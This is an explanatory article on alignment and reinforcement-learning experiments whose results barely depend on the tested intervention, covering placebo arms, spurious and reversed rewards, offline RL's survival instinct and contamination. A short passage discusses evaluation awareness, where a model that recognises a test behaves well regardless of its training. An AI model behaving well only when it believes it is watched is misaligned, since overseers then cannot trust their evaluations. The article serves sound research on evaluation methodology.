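# Alignment experiments whose measured outcome barely depends on the intervention being tested

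## What it means for a result not to depend on the intervention

Suppose a method for training or studying an AI system raises the score its developers care about. If the score rises almost as much when random noise replaces the component that was supposed to cause the improvement, the result barely depends on that component.

Several experiments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, have produced results that barely depend on the intervention being tested. In the best-known case, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. These two numbers alone don't establish that rewarding correct answers hardly matters, though that may be true. Interpreting them requires a few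 concepts, most of them borrowed from drug trials.

### The parts of an experiment

An intervention is what an experiment changes to see its effect. In medicine it might be a drug, and in alignment work it might be a reward, a set of human preference judgments, or an edit to one layer of a network. The outcome is what the experimenters measure afterwards, such as coughs per hour or the share of math problems a model solves. The gain is the difference between the outcome and a baseline, which is the score of the untreated model or of a simple alternative.

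A confound is something that changes along with the intervention and could produce the result by itself. Suppose a team trains a chatbot on examples of polite refusals, and the chatbot then gives fewer dangerous answers. It may have learned which requests to refuse, or the training may have made it worse at following instructions in general, which would also reduce the number of dangerous answers.

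A control group is the standard way to check whether a result depends on the intervention. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes the one major purpose of control groups as separating the outcomes that a treatment causes from those with other causes, such as the natural course of a disease or the patients' expectations.

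Machine learning researchers often use an ablation, removing or disabling one component to see whether the result still holds. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that too many papers proposed several changes without ablations, which hid the one that mattered. They cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements came from better tuning of the training settings, not from the new network designs their inventors had credited. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

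Lipton and Steinhardt add that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. One problem is that removing a component tends to remove other things with it. In many set-ups, for example, deleting the reward from a training run also stops the training, so the comparison mixes the effect of the reward's content with the effect of training itself.

In a clinical trial, an arm is one of the groups being compared, and a placebo arm controls for every influence on the outcome apart from the drug's own action. According to the FDA guidance, controlling for patients' faith in a pill is neither the only nor the major benefit, so the idea also applies to neural networks, where there is no patient. In an AI experiment, the placebo arm is a run in which the experimenters remove the information in the intervention, for example by making the reward random, and keep everything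 else the same, including the starting model, the questions and the number of training steps.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a small study, tested whether plain-language explanations from a language model help with judging how large a prediction's error is. One arm had no explanation, one had the explanation for the case at hand, and a placebo arm had an explanation from a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and chance could easily explain these differences. Confidence rose with the real explanations and probably with the placebo ones too, with no clear difference between them, so the mere presence of an explanation may have caused much of the increase.

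### Treated minus placebo

Suppose an untreated model scores 50 out of 100 on a test, a model given a placebo scores 68, and one given the real intervention scores 72.

The score rises from 50 in the untreated run to 72 in the treated run, a gain of 22 points. The placebo run reaches 68 without the information in the intervention, so only 4 of the 22 points come from that information. A paper with only untreated and treated arms could accurately report a 22-point gain, but it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to the information.

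*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics paper, includes this subtraction in its results. It tests add-ons that intervene in a robot's behaviour, and counts the failed attempts that an add-on turns into successes. But the robot's controller picks its actions partly at random, so some failed attempts succeed on a second try with no help. The paper therefore reruns the unaided robot, counts its "rescues" in the same way, and subtracts them. The seed, the number that normally fixes a run's random choices, controlled only the simulated scene here, and three unaided runs with the same seed disagreed in 39% to 60% of cases. With that much variation, a difference of 4 points could easily be luck.

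Eccles (2021), in *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, divides the response to a cough medicine into a pharmacological part and a placebo part. Subtracting the placebo arm isolates the pharmacological part only if the placebo part is equally large in both arms. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* distinguishes a further condition, strict additivity, which requires that the two parts neither strengthen nor weaken each other.

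This could plausibly fail in AI. Suppose the untreated model often stops before it reaches a final answer, and any training at all fixes this. The information in the real reward might have fixed it alone if the training process had not already done so. The subtraction would still put the information's contribution at 4 points.

Medicine has a version of this problem. *Are we drawing the right conclusions from randomised placebo-controlled trials?* (van Die, Bone and colleagues, 2009) cites analyses in which placebo duplicates 65% to 80% of the response to antidepressants. Either the drugs do little, or drug and placebo work through different mechanisms whose effects do not add together. The paper's own data came from 93 women who had completed a trial of a herbal treatment for menopausal symptoms, in which the herbs did no better than placebo. Anxiety at the start predicted more improvement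 in the placebo arm but less improvement in hot flushes and depression in the treated arm. If the same process had produced improvement in both arms, the same traits should have predicted it in both. The evidence is weak because the analysis was done after the fact, the sample was small and nobody had shown that the herbs work. Still, two arms can reach the same score through different processes, and comparing the scores alone will not show this.

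The safest claim is therefore that the 4 points measure only what the information added to a run that already had everything else.

### Three readings of a near-tie

When the placebo run scores 68 and the treated run scores 72, the obvious interpretation is that the ingredient has little or no effect and the rest of the procedure produces the gain. The network designs in Lipton and Steinhardt's example fit this interpretation, because their gains came from careful tuning rather than from what was new in the designs.

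The ingredient may also have an effect that the test cannot detect. In the FDA guidance, "assay sensitivity" means a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A test can lack it because outcomes are already near the top of the scale without the intervention. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* describes this ceiling effect in trials where patients on placebo improve so much that no drug could show its superiority. A test can also measure the wrong thing. If a training method makes a model more honest, a mathematics exam will not detect the change.

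A placebo can have a real effect of its own. Researchers testing psychiatric drugs that cause a dry mouth have sometimes used atropine as the placebo, because it also dries the mouth and so makes it harder for patients to tell which they were given. According to Eccles, atropine did so much better than expected that investigators suspected it was itself a psychiatric drug. Noise in a training run can also have a real effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that one common form of training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words.

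A placebo can also appear to have an effect because some of the people in the placebo group received the real treatment. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the finding that scientists who use language models publish more. As a placebo test, critics had replaced the detector of AI-written text with meaningless flags, some of them random, and had seen a similar rise in output around the flagged papers. The reply is that prolific authors have more papers to flag, and that real AI users were 1.3 to 1.5 times over-represented among the authors flagged this way. The defenders have an interest in this argument, and it does not prove their original finding, but it does show that a matching placebo result is not enough to conclude that there is no effect.

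These readings call for different responses. If the ingredient does nothing, developers can drop it and keep the rest of the method. If the test is at fault, they need another test. If the placebo itself has an effect, it deserves study as a method. More than one reading can be true at once.

Comparing the arms helps distinguish an ineffective intervention from an insensitive test. In the invented example, the untreated and placebo runs differed by 18 points, so the test can detect some differences, though it may be close to its ceiling or unable to detect what the ingredient adds. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, the three accuracies were nearly level, so the explanations may be useless, or the task may be one where no explanation could help. Adding an arm with a treatment already known to work would settle which. If that treatment scores well above the others, the test was able to show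 an improvement, and the near-tie between treated and placebo is stronger evidence that the intervention adds little.

### Why the cause matters for safety

For many purposes nobody needs to care. A translation model that scores 72 is worth 72 to its users, whatever got it there.

A claim that a method makes a system safer or better aligned is different because it also covers situations that weren't tested. Developers can't test every situation a model will face, so they have to infer how it will behave in the rest, and that inference depends on why it behaved well in the tests. If the chatbot trained on refusals learned to recognise dangerous requests, there is some reason to expect it to refuse new ones, but if it merely got worse at following instructions, the next upgrade in capability may bring the dangerous answers back.

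Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) faced this question on a larger scale in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR. They reviewed a claim by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim is true, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. Risk that is low for this reason may not stay low as the models become more capable.

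Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case against severe hidden misalignment partly on an assessment of how the models behave. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises the test might behave well in it regardless of its training, in which case an effective alignment method and a useless one would get the same score.

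The opposite error, rejecting an intervention that works, also does harm. Van Die and colleagues worry that medicine discards workable treatments because they did no better than placebo in trials that could not have shown a difference. A workable safety method could be discarded for the same reason.

### The settings

Most of the experiments covered here use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded more. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions, or words in the case of a language model. Developers use the reward to specify what they want, so the reward is the natural thing to replace with a placebo. A spurious reward is one that has little, no or even a negative relation to whether the response is correct.

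In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the system learns its policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour labelled with rewards, and never tries anything new. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) recommend that offline RL studies include a kind of placebo arm by training with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to isolate what pursuing the reward contributes.

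Language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains them to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two more stages. First, people say which of two answers they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these judgments to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The scores can reflect things other than quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone produced results close to those of standard RLHF.

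Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the model's answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This suits mathematics. Shao and colleagues changed the reward in this setting and kept the other experimental details constant. Tests in this setting can be weakened by contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it appears to work out.

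Other experiments examine a model's internals without changing the model. As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these activations, such as whether the sentence is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. In these experiments, the intervention being tested is whatever the model learned in training, and the control is a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing.

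## Offline reinforcement learning with zero, random and reversed rewards

In offline RL, an experimenter can easily make a placebo by overwriting the rewards in the recorded data and leaving everything else unchanged. Experimenters can't isolate the reward as cleanly in systems that gather their own experience, including the language models trained on random rewards, because changing the reward soon changes the experience too.

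Two research groups have run this test on standard benchmarks. Both found agents that performed well after training without any usable reward, and in some cases after training on a reward that penalised success.

### Looking for tasks that need a reward

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) came across the problem in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* while testing a method that trains a reward model on a person's preferences between pairs of recorded clips, then uses offline RL to train a policy on the model's scores. To find out whether the reward model had captured what the person wanted, they needed tasks on which a bad reward model produces a bad policy.

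They looked for such tasks in D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. They trained on the true rewards, then on zeros, then with every reward replaced by the dataset's average. They ran four algorithms and tabulated the scores of one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds. The scores below are from the journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023). For the robots hopper and halfcheetah, the end of a dataset's name describes the policy that was recorded: "random" if it acted at random, "medium" if it was partly trained and "expert" if it was fully trained.

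| Task | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

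Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. On hopper-medium, AWR scored 1152.1 with the true rewards and 1192.8 when every step had the same reward. With three seeds, the 40-point difference is probably noise, but AWR plainly didn't need the true rewards here. On maze2d-umaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a small maze, the same change lowered the score from 104.4 to 56.5. In that dataset the ball travels between randomly chosen places, so only the reward identifies the target.

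The "Random" column has the same value for every dataset of a given robot, so it appears to be the score of a policy that acts at random, not one trained on random rewards.

The last column is the authors' measure of how much a task depends on its reward. With T for the score under the true reward, and B and W for the best and worst of the three uninformative scores, it is

degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%

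For maze2d-umaze, T is 104.4, B is 56.5 and W is 49.5. The numerator is 47.9 and the denominator is 54.9, which gives 87.2%. The table lists 87.3%, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded scores. On hopper-medium, the constant reward scored higher than the true reward, so the numerator is zero.

In two of the 17 rows, the listed degradation does not match the scores. Both rows are from a simulated kitchen where all the scores are below 1. The table lists 25.0% for kitchen-complete, but the true and zero rewards both score 0.3, which would make the degradation zero. Rounding might explain that row, but not kitchen-mixed, which is listed at 16.7% even though the constant reward scores 0.5 and the true reward scores 0.3.

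Shin and colleagues kept the tasks with a degradation of more than 20%, to leave room for a learned reward to improve on an uninformative one. Five tasks qualified: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, kitchen-complete and halfcheetah-random, which is right at the threshold. The preprint selected the same five from the same scores, but it divided by the size of T and set the threshold at 25%. Under that formula, maze2d-umaze comes to 45.9% and halfcheetah-random to 539.1%. Because changing the denominator moves halfcheetah-random from the top of the ranking to the borderline, these percentages are useful for little beyond sorting tasks.

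The sorting matters, though, as the tests of the reward-learning method show. On their scale, a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. On hopper-medium, the best way of choosing which clips to compare reached 93.6, but the constant reward scores (1192.8 − 18.3) / (1152.1 − 18.3), or 103.6, so the high score is not evidence that the method recovered the reward. On maze2d-umaze, the best learned reward reached 93.5 and the constant reward scores only 12.8, so here the learned reward must have carried information about the goal. A simulated judge made the comparisons in these tests using the true reward. In a study with six human participants, the best version scored 122.6 on maze2d-medium, where the true reward gives 134.6 and a constant reward gives 30.5.

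Shin and colleagues also built their own tasks. For one, they recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long, and trained several policies on the same recordings with different preferences. One policy swung the pole clockwise for 128 of 200 steps on average, and another swung it counter-clockwise for 190, whereas each direction took up about 72 steps in the recordings. Since both policies came from identical data, only the reward can explain why they turn in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence that the reward affects the learned policy than a high score on hopper-medium would be.

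### What the length of an episode gives away

On hopper-medium, training with a constant reward scored 1192.8 and training with zero reward scored 963.6, even though the two rewards should be equally uninformative. The way AWR works explains the gap.

For each recorded action, AWR adds up the rewards that followed it, R, and subtracts V, an estimate of the total that usually follows from that situation. It then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp((R − V)/β), where β is a setting. If all the rewards are zero, R and V are zero too, so every weight is 1 and AWR copies all the recorded actions equally, which is called behavioural cloning. So 963.6 is roughly what behavioural cloning achieves on this dataset.

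Now suppose every step earns a reward of 1. From some position, one recorded run lasts 100 more steps before the robot falls and another lasts 300, so V is 200. If β is 100, the action before the short run gets a weight of exp(−1), about 0.37, and the action before the long run gets exp(1), about 2.7. AWR copies the second action about seven times as strongly as the first and learns to stay upright. Even though every step has the same reward, the point where a recording ends still carries information about what went wrong.

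The rest of the table fits this explanation. The constant reward beat zero on all five hopper datasets. Halfcheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. There, the constant reward beat zero on three datasets and did worse on two. The table has no error bars, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, had already warned about this in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. They built a toy world in which the agent can move between two positions for up to ten steps or leave, which ends the episode. In one version every step gives a reward of +1, so the agent should stay, and in the other every step gives a reward of -1, so it should leave. Many programs wrongly give the end of an episode a value of zero. If the learned rewards are mostly positive, the agent will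 then prolong the episode as long as possible, and if they are mostly negative it will end the episode as soon as possible, whatever the demonstrator did.

Of three implementations of one well-known imitation algorithm, two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third showed the opposite pattern. On a benchmark where long episodes are good, a coding detail would make the first two look like successful imitators.

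In the same toy world, a preference-learning program compared clips of equal length. Every step gave the same reward, so no clip was ever better than another, and the reward model kept its random starting values throughout training. Some runs still reached expert performance. Shin and colleagues cite Freire and colleagues for the broader claim that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to imitate a trained agent.

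### Training on the opposite of the goal

Li and colleagues tested the same weakness on a much larger scale and explained it. They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm problems. In place of the true rewards, they used zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Hopper's true reward is higher for staying upright and moving forward, so the reversed reward is higher for falling over.

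The experiments used five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are mathematically guaranteed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts which action would come next in a recording with a given total reward. The table shows ATAC's results, averaged over ten seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
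|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

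On hopper-medium, the ATAC policies trained with each of the three wrong rewards scored higher than those trained with the true one. They also scored roughly twice as high as the recorded behaviour, so imitation can't explain the result. The recorded robot stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. ATAC's policies stayed up for 808 steps with the true reward, and with each of the wrong rewards, including the one for falling over, they stayed up for more than 997.

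### The survival instinct

If an offline algorithm overestimates an action that isn't in its data, nothing will correct the mistake, and the finished policy may choose that action all the time. Designers therefore make the algorithm pessimistic, so that it assigns low values to whatever the data doesn't cover. Li and colleagues argue that this pessimism has a side effect they call a survival instinct, a tendency to favour policies that stay within the recorded data for as long as possible.

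The paper illustrates this with a small grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. The recorded runs are of poor quality. Runs that touched lava ended immediately, runs that found neither lava nor the key continued until time ran out, and runs that reached the key could stay there indefinitely.

To illustrate the effect of pessimism on these recordings with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm plans 12 steps ahead and values every step beyond the end of a recording at −5. One recorded run enters the lava after 3 steps, one wanders for 10 steps until time runs out, and one reaches the key and stays.

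| Recorded run | Steps without data | Value, true reward | Value, zero reward | Value, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in lava | 9 | −46 | −45 | −44 |
| Wanders | 2 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Reaches the key | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The order is the same in every column. Random rewards between 0 and 1 could add at most 3 points to the lava run and 10 to the wandering run, too few to put either ahead of the key run. The reward labels hardly matter because the penalty for running out of data far outweighs them. With a weaker penalty of −0.05 per step, the reversed reward would put the lava run ahead of the key run, at +0.55 compared with −1.

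In the paper's version of this grid, a pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards. Behavioural cloning failed because it copies each recorded action in proportion to how often it occurs, including actions that lead towards a recording ending early.

The general statement is a constrained optimisation problem. Write V(π, r) for the total reward r that a policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Let r̃ be the labels in the data, right or wrong, and let c be a cost of 1 for any action in a situation where the data never contains it, and 0 otherwise. The pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves

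maximise V(π, r̃) subject to V(π, c) ≤ 0

Since c is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must never leave the data. The algorithm's pessimism imposes this constraint, although it appears nowhere in the code. A pessimistic algorithm looks for a policy that does well even if everything outside the data is as bad as it could be. One such case is the reward r̃ − λc with a large λ, under which a policy can do well only if it stays inside the data.

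Li and colleagues prove this for ATAC, PSPI and several others, but not for IQL, CQL or the decision transformer. The proofs for individual algorithms assume a finite number of situations and actions, and the analysis does not account for the practical difficulty of finding the policy in question.

### Data that leads to good behaviour by itself

Staying within the data helps only if the data mostly leads to good outcomes. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. They define a dataset's bias as 1/ε if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, achieves a true return within about ε of the best possible.

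The bias can also arise when an optimal policy made all the recordings. Acting optimally is then the only way to stay within them, so the bias is infinite. This agrees with a conjecture by Shin and colleagues that expert recordings make the reward unnecessary because the algorithms end up imitating the expert. Their own evidence was weak, because AWR with the true reward scored 467.8 on halfcheetah-expert and 4096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, so it was hardly reproducing expert behaviour. ATAC's scores of 92 to 94 on halfcheetah-expert under all four rewards are better evidence.

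Recording length is a more surprising source. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the long recordings are the good ones, and on hopper-medium a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. The policy that made the recordings can be quite bad, as long as recordings of bad behaviour end early. This happens whenever someone steps in to prevent an accident or a time limit cuts off failed attempts.

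To estimate the bias of a dataset, the authors train on all three wrong rewards and measure the true returns J of the resulting policies. With J* as an estimate of the best possible return,

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0)

These estimates use 100 on the normalised scale as J*, the best possible score. ATAC's worst result on hopper-medium is 91.5, so the estimate is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12. On halfcheetah-medium its worst result is 41.4, so the estimate is 100 / (100 − 41.4), or about 1.7. If even the worst of the three runs reaches J*, the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite. This happened with ATAC on the expert datasets for hopper and for walker2d, a two-legged robot.

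The bias estimate is a less direct measure than it seems, because it depends on the algorithm as well as the data and leaves out the run with the true reward. CQL's worst score on hopper-medium is 36.9, which lowers the estimate to 1.6. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scores 2.2 with the true reward and with each of the wrong ones. The reward made no difference, yet the estimated bias is close to 1, the lowest value one would expect. The degradation formula of Shin and colleagues would give zero here, because it measures whether the true reward improves on a trivial one, while the bias estimate measures whether a trivial one is good enough.

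### Where the reward matters again

The theory predicts that training with wrong rewards will fail when there are many ways to stay inside the data and only some of them are good. Li and colleagues found such failures in two cases, and they treat them as no less important than the successes.

The "medium-replay" datasets mix recordings from many policies. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to between 48.1 and 77.2 with the wrong ones. PSPI's score fell from 101.4 with the true reward to 32.4 with zero reward. Its zero-reward policy stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but made little forward progress.

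Halfcheetah episodes never end early, so the recordings all have the same length. With the wrong rewards, ATAC scored about as well as behavioural cloning on halfcheetah-medium and far worse than it on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where the recordings range from very poor to nearly perfect. The true reward helped by at least 8 points on the first dataset and at least 45 on the second.

More varied data raises the best score that an algorithm can reach with a correct reward, but it also increases the damage that a wrong reward can do. This runs against common advice in the field, which favours data that is as varied as possible.

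The algorithms differ a good deal in how much the reward affects their scores. PSPI behaves much like ATAC. On hopper-medium, IQL scored between 53 and 63 with all four rewards, close to behavioural cloning at 53.3, while CQL ranged from 36.9 with random rewards to 89.0 with reversed ones. The decision transformer scored exactly 43.0 on halfcheetah-medium under every reward. That dataset has no length bias, so length bias can't be the cause, and the authors suggest that this algorithm is insensitive because it doesn't explicitly maximise reward. Two algorithms can therefore be insensitive to the reward for unrelated reasons, and readers can't tell which reason applies from the final scores alone.

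### Whether only the reward changed

The experiments of Li and colleagues depart from a strict placebo comparison in three ways, all of which they disclose.

For hopper and walker2d, the researchers deleted the moments at which the robot falls from the data for the wrong-reward runs, because if the data include falls, lying on the ground counts as staying inside the data. They kept the falls in the data for the main true-reward runs, so the two sets of runs differed in both reward and data. To separate the effects of these two differences, they also trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL on the true reward with the falls deleted.

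Deleting the falls usually changed ATAC's scores little, but hopper-random was the one exception. There, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored 18.8, so most of zero reward's advantage came from the deletion.

On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards and the falls deleted. But it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were deleted, so the deletion itself had broken the training. This is probably because CQL becomes unstable without any signal that an episode has ended, as the paper suggests. The same happened on the three other walker2d datasets that don't consist purely of expert recordings. These runs therefore can't show whether CQL needs the true reward.

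In the original Meta-World environment, every attempt lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and according to the paper such data has no positive bias in general. The researchers changed the environment so that an episode ends with a special flag when the robot arm reaches its goal. ATAC then did well on many tasks with the wrong rewards. On inserting a peg, it succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one, compared with 58% for behavioural cloning. However, the flag itself labels success, so the data still contained information about the goal after the rewards were overwritten.

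Li and colleagues still used the true reward to tune every algorithm except the decision transformer. For each combination of dataset and training reward, they tried up to four settings for the degree of pessimism and kept the one with the best true performance on two or three trial seeds. The reported scores come from ten new seeds, so they aren't simply lucky runs. But someone with no reward could not choose the setting this way and would probably get somewhat worse results.

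None of this undermines the main finding. On hopper-medium, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted from the data, still below its score with each of the three wrong rewards. Choosing one of four tuning settings can hardly explain why a policy trained with a reward for falling stays upright for 1,000 steps.

### Useful robustness or a broken benchmark

Li and colleagues describe offline RL as "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data is well biased. A good reward is often hard to write down, and it may be easier to collect recordings in which bad behaviour is cut short. Using such data could also be safer, because an agent could learn to treat patients well without anyone first recording harm to patients.

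The researchers tested safety on 16 simulated navigation tasks with hazards. They deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and ran ATAC on the rest with the ordinary reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks. At least one of the specialised safety algorithms, which had the full data, stayed within the limit on seven. On most of the tasks that involve moving in circles, ATAC's safety cost was several times the limit. The experiments used only three seeds.

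This robustness can help a company that wants a robot to stay on its feet, but it is a defect for anyone comparing algorithms or reward models. Shin and colleagues conclude that a high score on many of these tasks does not indicate a better learned reward, and Li and colleagues agree that the bias gives some algorithms a hidden advantage. A researcher who wants to know whether a reward model has captured a person's preferences learns almost nothing from hopper-medium and needs a task like the mazes, where a constant reward fails.

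The robustness is also a drawback for the company, because if the labels barely affect the policy, changing them is a poor way to correct it. Li and colleagues note that offline RL can absorb social biases, such as those about gender or race, from its recordings, and that relabelling the data with a different reward won't easily remove them. They also warn that if the bias in a dataset conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

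## Random and wrong rewards in the training of language models

In offline RL, the recordings can supply information that the reward lacks. RLVR has no recordings, because the model learns from answers it writes itself. Shao and colleagues still obtained most of the usual gain with random rewards, which seem to give the model nothing to learn from.

Other researchers have since varied the amount of error in the reward instead of removing all its information. In most of their experiments, the reward matters much more.

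### Five rewards for one model

The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba built for mathematics. The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common in RLVR. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward r of 0 or 1. GRPO then compares the answers to the same question with each other:

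advantage = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

Shao and colleagues trained the model for 300 steps with each of five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

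| Reward | Answers that earn a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer before training, out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match the model's most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
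| Format | Any answer that puts something inside the box meant for the final result | 13.8 |

The random reward is the cleanest placebo because it has no connection to what the model wrote. It produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, leaving 7.7 points attributable to information about correctness. The majority vote is often right, so rewarding agreement with it partly rewards correctness. The incorrect-label run used only questions on which the model's usual answer was wrong, so it differed from the standard run in its questions as well as its reward and is not a strict placebo comparison.

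The ranking of the spurious rewards depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the format reward had raised the score by 22.0 points and the random reward by 15.6, but by step 300 the format reward's gain had shrunk below the random reward's. All of these gains are far larger than the error of about 2 points from testing on only 500 questions.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a random reward. With a probability of zero, every answer got the same reward and the model did not change, as the formula implies. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. At 0.001, a group of 16 answers contains at least one reward only 1.6% of the time, so about one of the 64 questions in each step's batch affected the model.

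### Newer questions and other models

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder test with 30 questions. On the 2024 exam, correct rewards raised the model's score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the random and incorrect-label rewards by 10.2 each. On the 2025 exam, which came out after all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One question is worth 3.3 points, so the largest gain from the other rewards was little more than one extra question.

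Shao and colleagues suggest that spurious rewards have less to bring out on the 2025 questions because these are further from what the model learned in its original training. Another possible explanation is contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly made problems, which supports this explanation.

The same training affected other models very differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, improved with most of the rewards. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only when rewarded for correct answers. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about correctness. Shao and colleagues highlight twelve results for OLMo and Llama, six for each model: one for each of the five rewards and one for training on a single question with its correct answer. Eight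 of the twelve are losses, the largest of 11.5 points.

A placebo arm on OLMo2-7B would have shown that the reward was essential, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it showed that most of the gain did not need the reward. The difference doesn't follow model families exactly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that *Exploration vs Exploitation* found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the response to random rewards depends on the starting model and on the information in the prompt.

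### Mathematics written as code

To explain the difference, Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does and the other models don't. They found that it writes Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, even though it cannot run the code. They call this code reasoning.

In one example, the model has to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It writes a short program, writes 10.816653826391969 as the program's output without running it, and then gives the correct answer, 3√13.

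Before training, 60.9% of the answers with code were correct. For answers without code, the first version of the paper gives 28.0% in its introduction and 35.0% in a table. The lower figure must be the right one, because the two groups have to average out to the model's overall score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

Using 35.0 gives 51.8. The same calculation reproduces the starting scores of the other three models in the table, so the 35.0 is probably a mistake.

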